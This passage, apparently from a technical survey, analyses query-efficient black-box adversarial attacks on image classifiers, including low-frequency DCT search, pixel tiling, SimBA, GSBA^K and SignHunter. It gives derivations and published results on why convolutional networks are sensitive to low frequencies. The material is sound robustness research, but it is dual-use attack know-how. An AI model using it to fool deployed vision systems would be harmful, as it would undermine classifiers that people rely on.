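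Low-frequency changes are also easier to see. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, Sharma and colleagues could see the perturbations when they kept 128² or fewer patterns per colour, although people would still recognize the objects. Two attacks with the same budget may therefore differ in how visible their perturbations are.

### Tiles of identical pixels

The full Bandits attack smooths more coarsely, by dividing the image into tiles of 6 × 6 pixels and giving all the pixels in a tile the same entry, separately for each colour. On Inception v3 this reduces the dimension about 36-fold, to roughly 7,500. The tiles have sharp edges, so their patterns aren't purely low-frequency, but tiling, like the DCT, relies on the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives.

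Ilyas and colleagues had already added a time prior, which reuses the estimate from the previous step, so the table shows what the tiles contributed beyond that prior.

| Norm | Tiles | Average queries on images NES solved | Failure rate, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | no | 1,214 | 11.6% |
| ℓ∞ | yes | 703 | 4.6% |
| ℓ2 | no | 2,421 | 30.4% |
| ℓ2 | yes | 999 | 15.5% |

The tiles cut queries by a factor of 1.7 in ℓ∞ and 2.4 in ℓ2, far less than 36. Under the linear estimate, the saving is 36s, where s is the share held by the tiled subspace, so the implied shares are 0.048 and 0.067 (own arithmetic). A random subspace of the same size would hold a share of 0.028.

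Averaging a gradient over tiles projects it onto the tile subspace, so the cosine between the tiled gradient and the original is exactly √s (own derivation). The query counts imply cosines of 0.22 and 0.26. Ilyas and colleagues measured this cosine on 5,000 ImageNet images and called it "relatively high" even for large tiles, which suggests that tiling could save more queries than it did in the attack. If the cosine for six-pixel tiles were 0.5, the estimate would predict a ninefold saving.

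Part of the difference may come from the time prior. An attack that carries over a useful estimate depends less on new measurements, so making those measurements more efficient saves fewer queries. The comparison also leaves out the harder images that NES never solved. The tiles helped on some of these, as the drop in the failure rate shows.

Tiles can save queries even if the gradient looks noisy from one pixel to the next, because neighbouring derivatives need only be weakly correlated. If the derivatives average zero and pairs in the same tile have an average correlation c, then s is (1 + 35c)/36 and the saving is 1 + 35c (own derivation). The measured savings correspond to correlations of only 0.02 and 0.04, and a ninefold saving would require about 0.23.

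Square Attack likewise changes whole blocks of pixels together.

### One pattern at a time

In SimBA, published by Guo, Weinberger and colleagues, the attacker tries a set of mutually perpendicular patterns one at a time, without estimating a gradient. If adding a small multiple of a pattern lowers the score of the correct class, the attacker keeps the change; otherwise, they try subtracting it. The patterns are single pixel values in the pixel variant and cosine waves in the DCT variant, which concentrates on low frequencies.

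The linear estimate extends to this method. After trying m patterns from a subspace of k dimensions, the attacker has moved the right way along each one, but by the same distance whether its slope was large or small. If the slopes are roughly Gaussian, the total alignment is √(2/π) · √(sm/k). Each pattern takes one query if the first sign works and two if it doesn't, or 1.5 on average. The attack therefore takes about

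2.4 (k/s)(r/ε)²

queries, compared with 2(k/s)(r/ε)² for NES in the same subspace (own derivation). For single pixels chosen at random, k/s equals d. The advantage of the DCT variant over the pixel variant is again f²s.

By this calculation, the pixel variant should be slightly slower than NES. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) nevertheless say in *GSBA^K* that SimBA outperforms the attacks that estimate gradients. One possible reason is that SimBA checks the loss at every move, which would help if the loss isn't linear. Some of its apparent speed may also come from making larger changes, since it doesn't limit the total length of the perturbation. Reza and colleagues found that SimBA's perturbations at its default settings were often large, and few met a strict ℓ2 limit.

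### Choosing the reduction factor

The two smooth subspaces that Li and colleagues compared with PCA used bilinear resizing and the DCT. Their theorem gives the alignment that a labels-only attack can expect in any such subspace. With B perpendicular probes of very small length around a point on the decision boundary, the expected alignment is

c · √(sB/k)

where c lies between 2/π and 1. This is the formula for score-based attacks multiplied by c. At a boundary point, therefore, seeing only labels costs the attacker at most 36% of the alignment, although finding the boundary takes extra queries.

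The same theorem suggests that a small subspace also allows longer probes. Because of curvature, the guarantee weakens as probes get longer, and it weakens faster when k is large. For the same guaranteed fraction of the ideal alignment, the maximum probe length is proportional to 1/√k. With f = 4, a probe can be four times as long as in the full space (own derivation), which makes score differences easier to measure if the classifier rounds its scores.

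GSBA^K, a score-based attack from 2025, samples all its probes from low DCT frequencies. It estimates the gradient at the original image and moves along it until the label changes, then uses binary search to find the boundary. It then repeatedly estimates the gradient and searches along a semicircle for a boundary point closer to the original. It can also replace several of the network's top predictions at once.

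Reza and colleagues tested six reduction factors on a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images. An attack succeeded if it made two chosen wrong classes the network's top two predictions with a perturbation whose ℓ2 norm was at most 20.

| Factor f | Dimensions | Median length, 4,000 queries | Median length, 8,000 queries | Success, 4,000 queries | Success, 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 15.82 | 10.30 | 47% | 89% |
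| 2 | 37,632 | 12.55 | 8.47 | 59% | 94% |
| 3 | about 16,700 | 11.74 | 7.05 | 64% | 95% |
| 4 | 9,408 | 9.29 | 5.72 | 72% | 99% |
| 6 | about 4,200 | 11.72 | 6.40 | 66% | 97% |
| 8 | 2,352 | 10.22 | 6.92 | 68% | 96% |

(The dimensions other than 9,408 are own arithmetic.)

With f = 4, the attack found shorter changes after 4,000 queries than the full-space version did after 8,000. On a linear loss, the length reached with a fixed number of slopes is proportional to √(k/s), so these medians imply a threefold saving and a share of 0.18 to 0.20. For f = 2, the implied share is 0.37 to 0.40 (own arithmetic). Other experiments gave slightly higher shares, 0.25 for f = 4 and 0.45 for f = 2.

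The white-box experiment doesn't fit this pattern. The patterns for f = 8 are all included in those for f = 4, so they can't hold 0.40 of the same gradients if the larger set holds about 0.20. The two experiments had different goals, and forcing two chosen classes to the top is much harder than causing any error. The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows the exact gradient and may move to points where low-frequency slopes are steeper than at the original image. The black-box figures are more relevant for predicting query counts, and they show a reduction by a factor of about two to three.

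Results for GSBA^K also test the rule that slopes grow as (r/ε)². If the rule is correct, halving the budget while quadrupling the queries should leave the success rate unchanged. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 that had to change only the top prediction, the attack succeeded on 85.3% of 1,000 images with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 5,000 queries, and on 84.5% with a budget of 1 and 20,000 queries. A budget of 4 with 5,000 queries gave 98.0%, and a budget of 2 with 20,000 gave 98.7%. Targeted attacks fit the rule less well. A budget of 4 with 5,000 queries gave 36.3%, and a budget of 2 with 20,000 gave 47.5%.

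### When the subspace is too small

On a linear loss, √s must be at least r/ε, so a share s of 0.20 rules out images whose distance ratio r/ε exceeds 0.45. The share implied for six-pixel tiles is 0.05 to 0.07, which lowers the limit to about 0.22 to 0.26 (own arithmetic).

The attacker often runs out of queries before reaching this limit. In the full space of Inception v3, NES with 10,000 queries reaches an alignment of only 0.137. An image with a distance ratio of 0.2 would be out of its reach but still within the limit for tiles. This may be why the tiles lowered the failure rate on Inception v3. On VGG16, however, the full Bandits attack failed more often than NES under an ℓ2 budget, on 17.2% of images compared with 11.6%. The tiles may not be the cause, because Bandits also uses the time prior and its settings came from Inception v3.

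Even white-box attacks often fail when restricted to very small subspaces. In a 147-dimensional subspace, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 56% of images, although it had no fixed limit on perturbation size. With a linear loss and no such limit, any nonzero share of the gradient in the subspace would be enough for the attack to succeed. The failures must therefore come from the loss's curvature, the valid range of pixel values or the optimizer (own observation).

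The search space can't be reduced as much when images are small. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with full access to its gradients and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network's error rate was 54.6% when the attack used the full space, 46.4% when it used 16 × 16 patterns per colour, and 26.5% when it used 4 × 4 patterns. These rates include the about 13% of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Sharma and colleagues suggest that images this small don't have a wide enough range of frequencies for low ones to offer an advantage.

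The attacker knows neither s nor r in advance, so it has to find the best f for each image by trial. For the boundary attack, Guo and colleagues started runs with f = 4, 8, 16 and 32, and dropped the less successful half every 500 iterations until one setting remained. When they kept f fixed, the larger subspaces made fast progress for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while the smaller ones were slower at first but eventually found small perturbations. The linear estimate predicts the opposite, with small subspaces fast at first and large ones better in the end.

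## Where the sensitivity to low frequencies comes from

Low-frequency search saves queries on ImageNet networks, but the perturbations that white-box attacks find for undefended networks often contain a lot of high-frequency detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes a common belief that adversarial perturbations lie mainly at high frequencies. That belief led several groups to propose JPEG compression as a defence, but those defences failed. Low-frequency search can still work on these networks because low frequencies can hold a small share of the gradient's energy (its squared length) and still have high energy per dimension.

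### Total energy and energy per dimension

Under an ℓ2 budget, a white-box attacker moves along the gradient, so the perturbation has the same mix of frequencies as the gradient. A black-box attacker uses queries for each dimension it searches, so the gradient's energy per dimension matters more than its total energy. In an invented example with a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, the lowest frequencies make up 1/64 of the dimensions and hold 20% of the gradient's energy.

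| Patterns searched | Dimensions | Share of energy | Energy per dimension (average = 1) | Slopes needed at r/ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1/64 | 2,352 | 20% | 12.8 | 118 |
| All the others | 148,176 | 80% | 0.81 | 1,852 |
| Full space | 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1,505 |

(All figures are own arithmetic.)

Searching only the low frequencies requires measuring about one-thirteenth as many slopes as searching the full space, even though four-fifths of the gradient's energy is at higher frequencies. In real networks, the energy seems to be spread more evenly. The query counts for GSBA^K imply that the lowest-frequency sixteenth of the dimensions holds about 20% of the energy, so searching only those dimensions requires a third as many slopes.

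Some published sensitivity profiles show energy per frequency band rather than per dimension. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) take the Fourier transform of the input gradient, which splits it into waves much as the DCT does. They group the waves into rings by frequency and report each ring's share of the total energy. Higher-frequency rings contain more waves, so a flat profile means that the energy per wave falls as frequency rises. For a 224 × 224 image, suppose the energy is split equally among the 112 rings inside the largest circle, with none in the corners. The lowest 14 rings would then hold 12.5% of the energy in 1.2% of the dimensions, and searching only those rings would take a tenth as many slopes (own arithmetic). Krishnamachari and colleagues report that undefended ImageNet networks are sensitive to a wide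 range of frequencies, which is compatible with a large saving from low-frequency search.

### Which frequencies networks respond to

Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for an undefended CIFAR-10 network spread their energy evenly over all frequencies. If the gradient's energy were spread that evenly, low-frequency search would save no queries. PGD itself may cause some of this evenness, because under an ℓ∞ budget it uses only the signs of the derivatives, which adds high frequencies. If two neighbouring derivatives are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.1, their signs have a correlation of only 0.064 (own calculation).

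Yin and colleagues also tested sensitivity by adding one wave at a time to many images and recording the error rate for each frequency. They call the result a Fourier heat map. The waves had an ℓ2 norm of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet. On both datasets, the undefended networks were very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

This result is compatible with the success of low-frequency attacks, because "all but the lowest" frequencies include most of the patterns those attacks use. The ImageNet heat map shows only the 63 × 63 lowest frequencies, about 8% of the total. The highest of them has 31 waves across the image, and a DCT search with f = 4 goes up to about 28 (own arithmetic). Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) tested the whole range on ImageNet in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* and found that networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively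 robust to high ones.

A wave with an ℓ2 norm of 15.7 is about four times as large as a typical ℓ2 budget, so heat maps may not reflect the gradient near the image. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the distance to the decision boundary. They used DeepFool, a white-box attack that finds small adversarial changes by repeatedly treating the network as linear, and confined it to one band of DCT patterns at a time, with the same number of dimensions in each band. On a linear loss, the distance within a band is r/√s, where r is the unrestricted distance and s is the band's share of the gradient's energy. If the boundary is three times as far away in one band as in another, the first band therefore holds a ninth as much energy (own arithmetic).

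For a LeNet trained on MNIST and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency bands and far in high-frequency ones. For a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, the distances were much more uniform. The differences between bands disappeared when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the DCT patterns with random directions.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found the same split between datasets. They ran PGD on ResNet-18 networks and applied the DCT to the gradient of the highest class score. The gradients leaned towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but towards low and middle frequencies on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a dataset derived from it. VGG-16 networks showed the same pattern. Maiya and colleagues attribute the common belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency to the use of CIFAR-10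 in most of the early experiments.

Image size could explain the difference between datasets. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it can hold at most 16 waves across. In a 224-pixel photograph, these frequencies would all fit in the low-frequency subspace for f = 7 (own arithmetic). A network that responded equally to all frequencies up to 16 waves and ignored higher ones would have a flat profile on CIFAR-10 and a low-frequency one on ImageNet. To test this, Maiya and colleagues trained networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and report similar behaviour. But they give averaged maps rather than numbers, so size may still explain part of the difference.

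### Spectral bias concerns a different kind of frequency

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. They trained a six-layer network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves had up to ten times the amplitude. On MNIST, they added to the target labels a wave whose value depended on the length of the image vector. Low-frequency waves harmed the network's validation performance, but high-frequency waves barely lowered its best validation score because the network learned them only late in training.

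Spectral bias does not by itself imply that networks are sensitive to smooth perturbations, because it concerns the frequency of the function a network learns rather than spatial frequency. A function's frequency describes how quickly its output changes as the image changes, while spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across one image. In the function sin(c v·x), where x is the image and v is a pattern of length 1, the constant c sets the function's frequency and v sets the spatial frequency. Since c and v can be chosen independently, a function can vary slowly and still respond only to the finest detail, as it does when c is small and v is a checkerboard.

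A fully connected network has no built-in preference for smooth patterns. If its initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers, rotating every training image by the same orthogonal matrix doesn't change how likely plain gradient descent is to produce any given classifier, expressed in the rotated coordinates (own derivation). Any preference for smooth patterns must therefore come from the images. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves a form of spectral bias for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. All directions are equivalent there, so the result cannot favour a smooth pattern over a checkerboard (own observation). *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends the theory to convolutional networks, but it defines spectral bias as a preference for functions that depend on the network and the data, and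 these need not be spatially smooth.

Spectral bias could still favour low spatial frequencies indirectly. Natural images differ more from one another in their smooth patterns than in their fine detail. A function that changes slowly can therefore separate classes by smooth patterns, but it would have to change quickly to separate them by faint detail (own reasoning). *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found some support for this by adding waves to CIFAR-10 labels along chosen image directions. The networks most readily learned waves along the low spatial frequencies that are common in natural images.

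But fully trained CIFAR-10 networks have decision boundaries at similar distances in low- and high-frequency directions, and their gradients are weighted towards high frequencies. So what a network learns most easily doesn't reliably predict its sensitivity after training.

### The power spectrum of natural images

Yin and colleagues confirmed that CIFAR-10 images have most of their energy at low frequencies. But a network need not be most sensitive to the patterns that are strongest in its training images, as a linear classifier shows. Suppose the patterns are uncorrelated, the classes are balanced, and a pattern's strength has standard deviation σ and correlation c with the label. After one step of gradient descent from zero, the classifier's weight on that pattern is proportional to cσ. After a complete least-squares fit, it is proportional to c/σ (own derivation). If two patterns are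 equally informative and one is ten times as strong, the strong pattern has ten times the weight of the other after the first step but only a tenth of it after the complete fit, because a fully trained classifier has to amplify a weak pattern to use it.

The power spectrum therefore can't explain the profiles on its own. CIFAR-10 images also have their energy concentrated at low frequencies, yet networks trained on them don't respond mainly to low frequencies.

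Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues separated a direction's variance from its usefulness for classification in an artificial dataset with 100 dimensions. The two classes differed by a small shift of ±ε along one direction and alternated in widely spaced clusters along another. Either direction was enough to classify every example, but using the clusters required the network to switch repeatedly between classes. When ε was above 0.5, the network used only the small shift, even though the direction it ignored had about 1,200 times as much variance at ε = 1 (own arithmetic). When ε was below 0.2, the network relied on the clusters instead.

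Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours boundaries that keep each class in one connected region. Their experiment used a fully connected network on artificial data, but it shows that a network can base its boundary on a very faint pattern if that pattern separates the classes in a simple way.

### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. If the image wraps around at its edges, a linear convolutional layer turns any wave into another wave of the same frequency, changing only its strength and phase. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that a stack of such layers amplifies some single-frequency wave, with some mixture of colours, at least as much as any other input. Skip connections and batch normalization, two common components of these networks, don't change this result.

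This explains why waves are effective, but not why low frequencies should be more effective than high ones, since the filters could amplify any frequency. Because the filters are small, they respond similarly to neighbouring frequencies, so sensitivity tends to form broad patches in the heat maps. Tsuzuku and Sato saw this when they trained layers with 3 × 3 filters to respond to a single frequency.

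Average pooling favours low frequencies. Averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels cancels a checkerboard, but a horizontal wave with a period of 16 pixels keeps 98% of its amplitude (own calculation). Stride, which makes a layer skip positions, has a less predictable effect. If a layer samples every second pixel of an alternating pattern, all the samples are the same, so high frequencies can pass through as low ones. Under Tsuzuku and Sato's theorem, the inputs that a layer with stride s amplifies most can mix up to s² frequencies.

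They tested the theory by adding a single wave to every image. For ImageNet, they chose one frequency for all four networks and used an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255. The table shows the percentage of images whose predicted class changed, with the best precomputed universal perturbation from earlier work for comparison.

| Network | Random noise | Single wave | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 45.5% |
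| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 49.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 56.0% |

A single wave had most of the effect of a universal perturbation, and finding it required no access to gradients. On CIFAR-10, single waves changed the predictions of four convolutional networks on 51% to 82% of images. Changing a single pixel as much as possible had almost no effect in any setting.

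Fully connected networks trained on the same small-image datasets mostly lacked these sensitive frequencies, so convolution must contribute to the sensitivity. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so a wave that disturbs them in one image is likely to disturb them in another. A fully connected network can learn different patterns for different positions, and may be sensitive to smooth changes but not to any wave that spans the whole image (own reasoning).

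The wave theorem is much less informative about vision transformers. ViT-B/16 first cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. For that step, the theorem allows each of the most amplified inputs to mix 256 frequencies, and it doesn't cover the attention layers that follow (own observation). The experiments by Yin, Tsuzuku, Ortiz-Jiménez, Maiya and their colleagues used only convolutional and fully connected networks. In Krone and colleagues' 2026 tests, Square Attack needed about the same average number of queries on ViT-B/16 as on Inception v3, so changing whole blocks of pixels works on transformers too. Its median was about three times as high on the transformer, however. These counts are only indirect evidence of sensitivity to low frequencies, because squares have sharp edges and so don't isolate the effect of frequency.

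### Swapping the frequencies in the training data

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether low-frequency sensitivity comes from the network or the data. They applied the DCT to every training image, reversed the order of the coefficients so that low and high frequencies swapped places, and transformed the result back. The resulting images look unrecognizable, but they contain the same information, and the distance between any two is unchanged. If convolution were the cause, networks trained on these images should still be most sensitive to low frequencies.

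When networks were trained on the flipped images, the boundary was close in the high-frequency bands and far away in the low-frequency ones, for both MNIST and ImageNet. The profile wasn't an exact mirror image of the original, so architecture probably has some influence. The flipped images were also harder to learn on ImageNet, where ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.15% to 68.12%, although Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stopped that training run early and didn't tune it. On MNIST, LeNet's accuracy was almost identical, at 99.35% and 99.34%.

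Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also removed frequencies instead of swapping them. When they trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images without high frequencies, the decision boundary moved far from the images in the high-frequency bands. This network scored 89.67% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, about three points below the 93.03% of a network trained on them. The network trained on ordinary images scored only 27.45% on images without high frequencies, because it depended on fine detail that it mostly didn't need. A few more epochs of training on the filtered images removed this dependence.

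Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly deleted frequencies, then tested them on intact images. They divided the 64 patterns of an 8 × 8 DCT block into four bands. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest band had little or no effect on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The ranking matches the sensitivity profiles, which suggests that networks become sensitive to the frequencies they need for classification.

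Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues go further and claim that networks create boundaries only where the training data contain features that help distinguish the classes. Even if this is right, it doesn't explain which of those features a network will use. When they removed the low frequencies from MNIST, a ResNet-18 still reached 98.71% accuracy using the high ones, which networks trained on ordinary MNIST barely use. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images filtered to leave only faint, high-frequency detail, and it reached about 50% accuracy. High frequencies are informative in both datasets, but networks trained on unfiltered images mostly use low ones.

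The swap shows that this choice depends on some property of the data. That property could be the strength of the patterns or how simply they separate the classes, because reversing the coefficients moves both (own observation). The CIFAR-10 profiles and the artificial dataset are both evidence that strength alone doesn't explain the choice.

### Changing the training method

Adversarial training changes the profile without changing the architecture or the original images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it moved the boundary further from the images at all frequencies, with the largest increases at high ones. This is surprising because on CIFAR-10 the perturbations added during training had almost all their energy at low frequencies. The researchers conclude that small changes to training images along some directions can make a network stop using features in completely different directions.

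Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, much like natural images. Training with Gaussian noise also made networks more robust to high frequencies and less robust to the lowest ones. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) describes adversarial training as a shift from high-frequency features to more robust low-frequency ones. Maiya and colleagues saw this shift on CIFAR-10, but their ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks already leaned towards low frequencies before adversarial training. In those networks, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without reversing this tendency.

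Low-frequency search can save a larger proportion of queries on adversarially trained networks than on undefended ones. The invented gradient from earlier has 20% of its energy in the lowest 1/64 of the dimensions. If adversarial training halves all its other components, the low-frequency share rises to 50%. The smallest adversarial change becomes 1.58 times as long, so a search of the full space needs 2.5 times as many slopes, while a low-frequency search needs the same number as before (own arithmetic). This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

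Krishnamachari and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for gradient energy in unwanted frequency rings. This shifted the sensitivity of convolutional networks towards the frequencies they chose, so the images and architecture don't fully determine that sensitivity. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also concludes that the frequencies in a perturbation depend on both the dataset and the trained model.

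For ordinary training, though, the swapped images are the best evidence, because the profile reversed while the network design stayed the same. This suggests that undefended convolutional networks are sensitive to low frequencies mainly because of their training data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that this explains why low-frequency attacks need fewer queries, but they didn't count queries. If they are right, searching smooth patterns works because the network learned from images like those in ImageNet, whose classes differ at low frequencies.

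## Estimating signs instead of full gradients

SignHunter and Square Attack search only for a good pattern of signs, without estimating how large any derivative is, and they use far fewer queries than NES. This may be because signs take fewer queries to recover than full derivatives, or because an attack can succeed even when many of its signs are wrong. But both attacks also change many neighbouring values together, which could save queries for a reason unrelated to signs.

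### The best step is a corner of the budget

For a linear loss with an ℓ∞ budget, the best step is the FGSM step. It uses only the signs of the derivatives, because each pixel value can change by the full ε independently of the others. The allowed changes form a cube in d dimensions, and the best perturbation is one of its 2^d corners.

In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran PGD until it converged on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that most values of the perturbation ended at +ε or −ε. ImageNet gave similar results, so good perturbations seem to lie near corners of the ℓ∞ ball even when the loss is curved.

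The sizes of the derivatives still determine how much each wrong sign reduces the increase in loss. A pattern of signs raises the loss by ε times the sum of all the absolute derivatives, minus 2ε times the sum of those whose signs were guessed wrong. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step also depends on the sizes. If the derivatives are roughly Gaussian, a step that changes every value equally and gets every sign right has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the gradient (own calculation).

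### SignHunter on eight values

SignHunter starts with a guess at all the gradient signs and flips them in smaller and smaller blocks. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly set the probe size equal to the perturbation budget, so each image they query is already a complete candidate attack at a corner of the cube of allowed perturbations.

In an invented example, the gradient is (3, 2, 1, −2, −2, −3, −1, 3) and the first guess is +1 everywhere. The slope along that guess is 1, and the largest possible slope for any choice of signs is 17.

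| Query | Values flipped | Slope | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | starting guess |
| 2 | all | −1 | no |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | −7 | no |
| 4 | 5 to 8 | 7 | yes |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | −3 | no |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 9 | yes |
| 7 | 5 and 6 | −1 | no |
| 8 | 7 and 8 | 13 | yes |

Six of the eight signs are now right, and the two wrong ones belong to derivatives of size 1. Eight more queries, one for each value, correct both signs and raise the slope to 17.

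Flipping one value at a time would have tested every sign in only nine queries. SignHunter is ahead only early on. After four queries its slope is 7, while an attacker testing the first three values one at a time would still be at 1. This early lead matters more for a large image, where attacks stop long before they have tested every value. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give the full search as about 2d queries for an image with d values, or 536,406 for Inception v3, but their attack fooled that network on 98% of images with an average of 579 queries.

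On a linear loss with unrelated derivatives, SignHunter should be no faster than NES. Suppose the starting signs are random and the attack has finished a round with m blocks, which takes 2m queries including all earlier rounds. Each block then contributes the absolute value of a random sum, and together the blocks achieve a fraction √(m/d) of the largest possible rise in the loss. NES achieves the same fraction when it uses 2m queries on m random directions (own derivation). Any attack could save at most half of NES's queries in this setting, because each query yields at most one new slope and NES uses two queries per slope.

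The measured saving is larger than this simple model predicts. In Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's tests on Inception v3, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, NES averaged 1,536 queries and failed on 26% of images. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages are about 3,740 for NES and 770 for SignHunter, by my calculation. SignHunter must therefore exploit some property that the model leaves out.

### Recovering every sign

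Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly motivate their method with a result about a different kind of query. Suppose the attacker could submit any pattern of signs and learn how many of them were wrong, a number known as the Hamming distance. They cite a 2012 theorem by Vaishampayan that finding all d signs then takes at least

d / log₂(d + 1)

queries. Counting gives the same bound. Each answer is one of d + 1 numbers, so m answers can distinguish at most (d + 1)^m patterns, and there are 2^d patterns to tell apart. For d = 268,203 the bound is about 14,900 queries, 18 times fewer than d (own arithmetic).

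Their paper says that this view "guarantees" such a query complexity, but the theorem is a lower bound. It shows that an attacker needs at least 14,900 queries, not that 14,900 are enough. The upper bound they prove is d queries. Even the lower bound is more than eight times the 1,735 queries that NES averaged on Inception v3.

A classifier's scores give the attacker a slope, in which each sign counts in proportion to the size of its derivative, rather than the number of wrong signs. If every derivative had the same known size, the attacker could calculate the number of wrong signs from the slope. With unknown sizes, recovering every sign takes as many slopes as recovering the whole gradient. Suppose there are two derivatives and the slope along (1, 1) is 1. The gradient could be (3, −2) or (−2, 3), which have opposite signs in both places. After fewer than d slopes, some direction v is perpendicular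 to every direction the attacker has probed. Adding any multiple of v to the gradient g leaves all the measured slopes unchanged, and a large enough multiple reverses at least one sign (own derivation). The logarithmic saving therefore comes from knowing the sizes of the derivatives, not from seeking only their signs.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried converting slopes into approximate Hamming distances so that they could use an existing search method. For the conversion, they measured some derivatives individually and used their average size. In a toy problem with 80 derivatives of equal size, the search used 21 queries for sampling and found every sign after one more. When the derivatives had two different sizes, it used 51 queries and ended with four signs wrong. They found that derivatives in real networks have fairly similar sizes, but they still chose SignHunter, which works directly with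 slopes.

### Optimization theory keeps the dimension

Convergence theory doesn't show that estimating signs takes few queries either. Zeroth-order signSGD estimates a gradient from function values and steps along the signs of the estimate. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly cite a 2019 paper by Liu and colleagues for its convergence rate, which is of order √(d/T) after T steps in dimension d. For a fixed accuracy, T must therefore grow in proportion to d.

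*Leveraging Coordinate Momentum in SignSGD and Muon* (2025) analyses a newer version that updates its estimate one coordinate at a time and averages it over successive steps. The bound for this version has an extra factor of d compared with sign methods that use true gradients. When function values are noisy, methods without this averaging are guaranteed only to come near a solution.

Methods that also estimate the sizes of the gradient's components depend on the dimension d in a similar way. For plain zeroth-order gradient descent with P random directions per step, *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) gives a bound of order √(dL/(PT)) on the average squared length of the gradient over T steps, where L is the smoothness constant. The two rates use different measures of progress, so we can't use them to rank the methods, but in both cases the number of steps needed to reach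 a fixed target is proportional to d.

Zeroth-order signSGD did only slightly better than NES on Inception v3, with an average of 1,055 queries and a failure rate of 23%. Under an ℓ∞ budget, NES also steps by the signs of its gradient estimate, so the two attacks are nearly the same.

### How many signs can be wrong

An estimate with alignment ρ gets more than half of its signs right, but often only slightly more. Assume that each true derivative and its estimate follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ. After scaling, the estimate is ρ times the true derivative plus √(1 − ρ²) times independent noise. If we plot the true derivative against the noise, every angle is equally likely. The true derivative changes sign across one line through the origin and the estimate across another, with an angle of arccos(ρ) between the lines. The signs disagree only in the two wedges between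 them, so the share of correct signs is

1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The table gives this share for an Inception v3 input, with the number of random slopes an attacker would need.

| Alignment ρ | Slopes, about ρ²d | Correct signs | Share of the largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 107 | 50.6% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 671 | 51.6% | 5% |
| 0.08 | 1,717 | 52.5% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 10,728 | 56.4% | 20% |
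| 0.5 | 67,051 | 66.7% | 50% |

(All figures are own calculation.)

At ρ = 0.08, about 127,000 of the 268,203 signs are wrong and 52.5% are correct. If all derivatives had the same size, this would give 5% of the largest possible rise. The estimate gives 8% because its errors fall more often on small derivatives, whose signs affect the rise least. This explains why about 60% of signs had to be correct for a 20% rise in the noisy FGSM experiment, which randomized signs regardless of the derivatives' size.

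How many wrong signs an attack can tolerate depends on the image's distance to the decision boundary. Moon and colleagues ran white-box PGD on 10,000 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. With a budget of 0.01, it fooled the network on 99.5% of them, so almost every image is at most 0.01 from the boundary, a fifth of the usual budget of 0.05. On a linear loss, 56.4% correct signs would be enough for all the images within that distance at the usual budget (own arithmetic).

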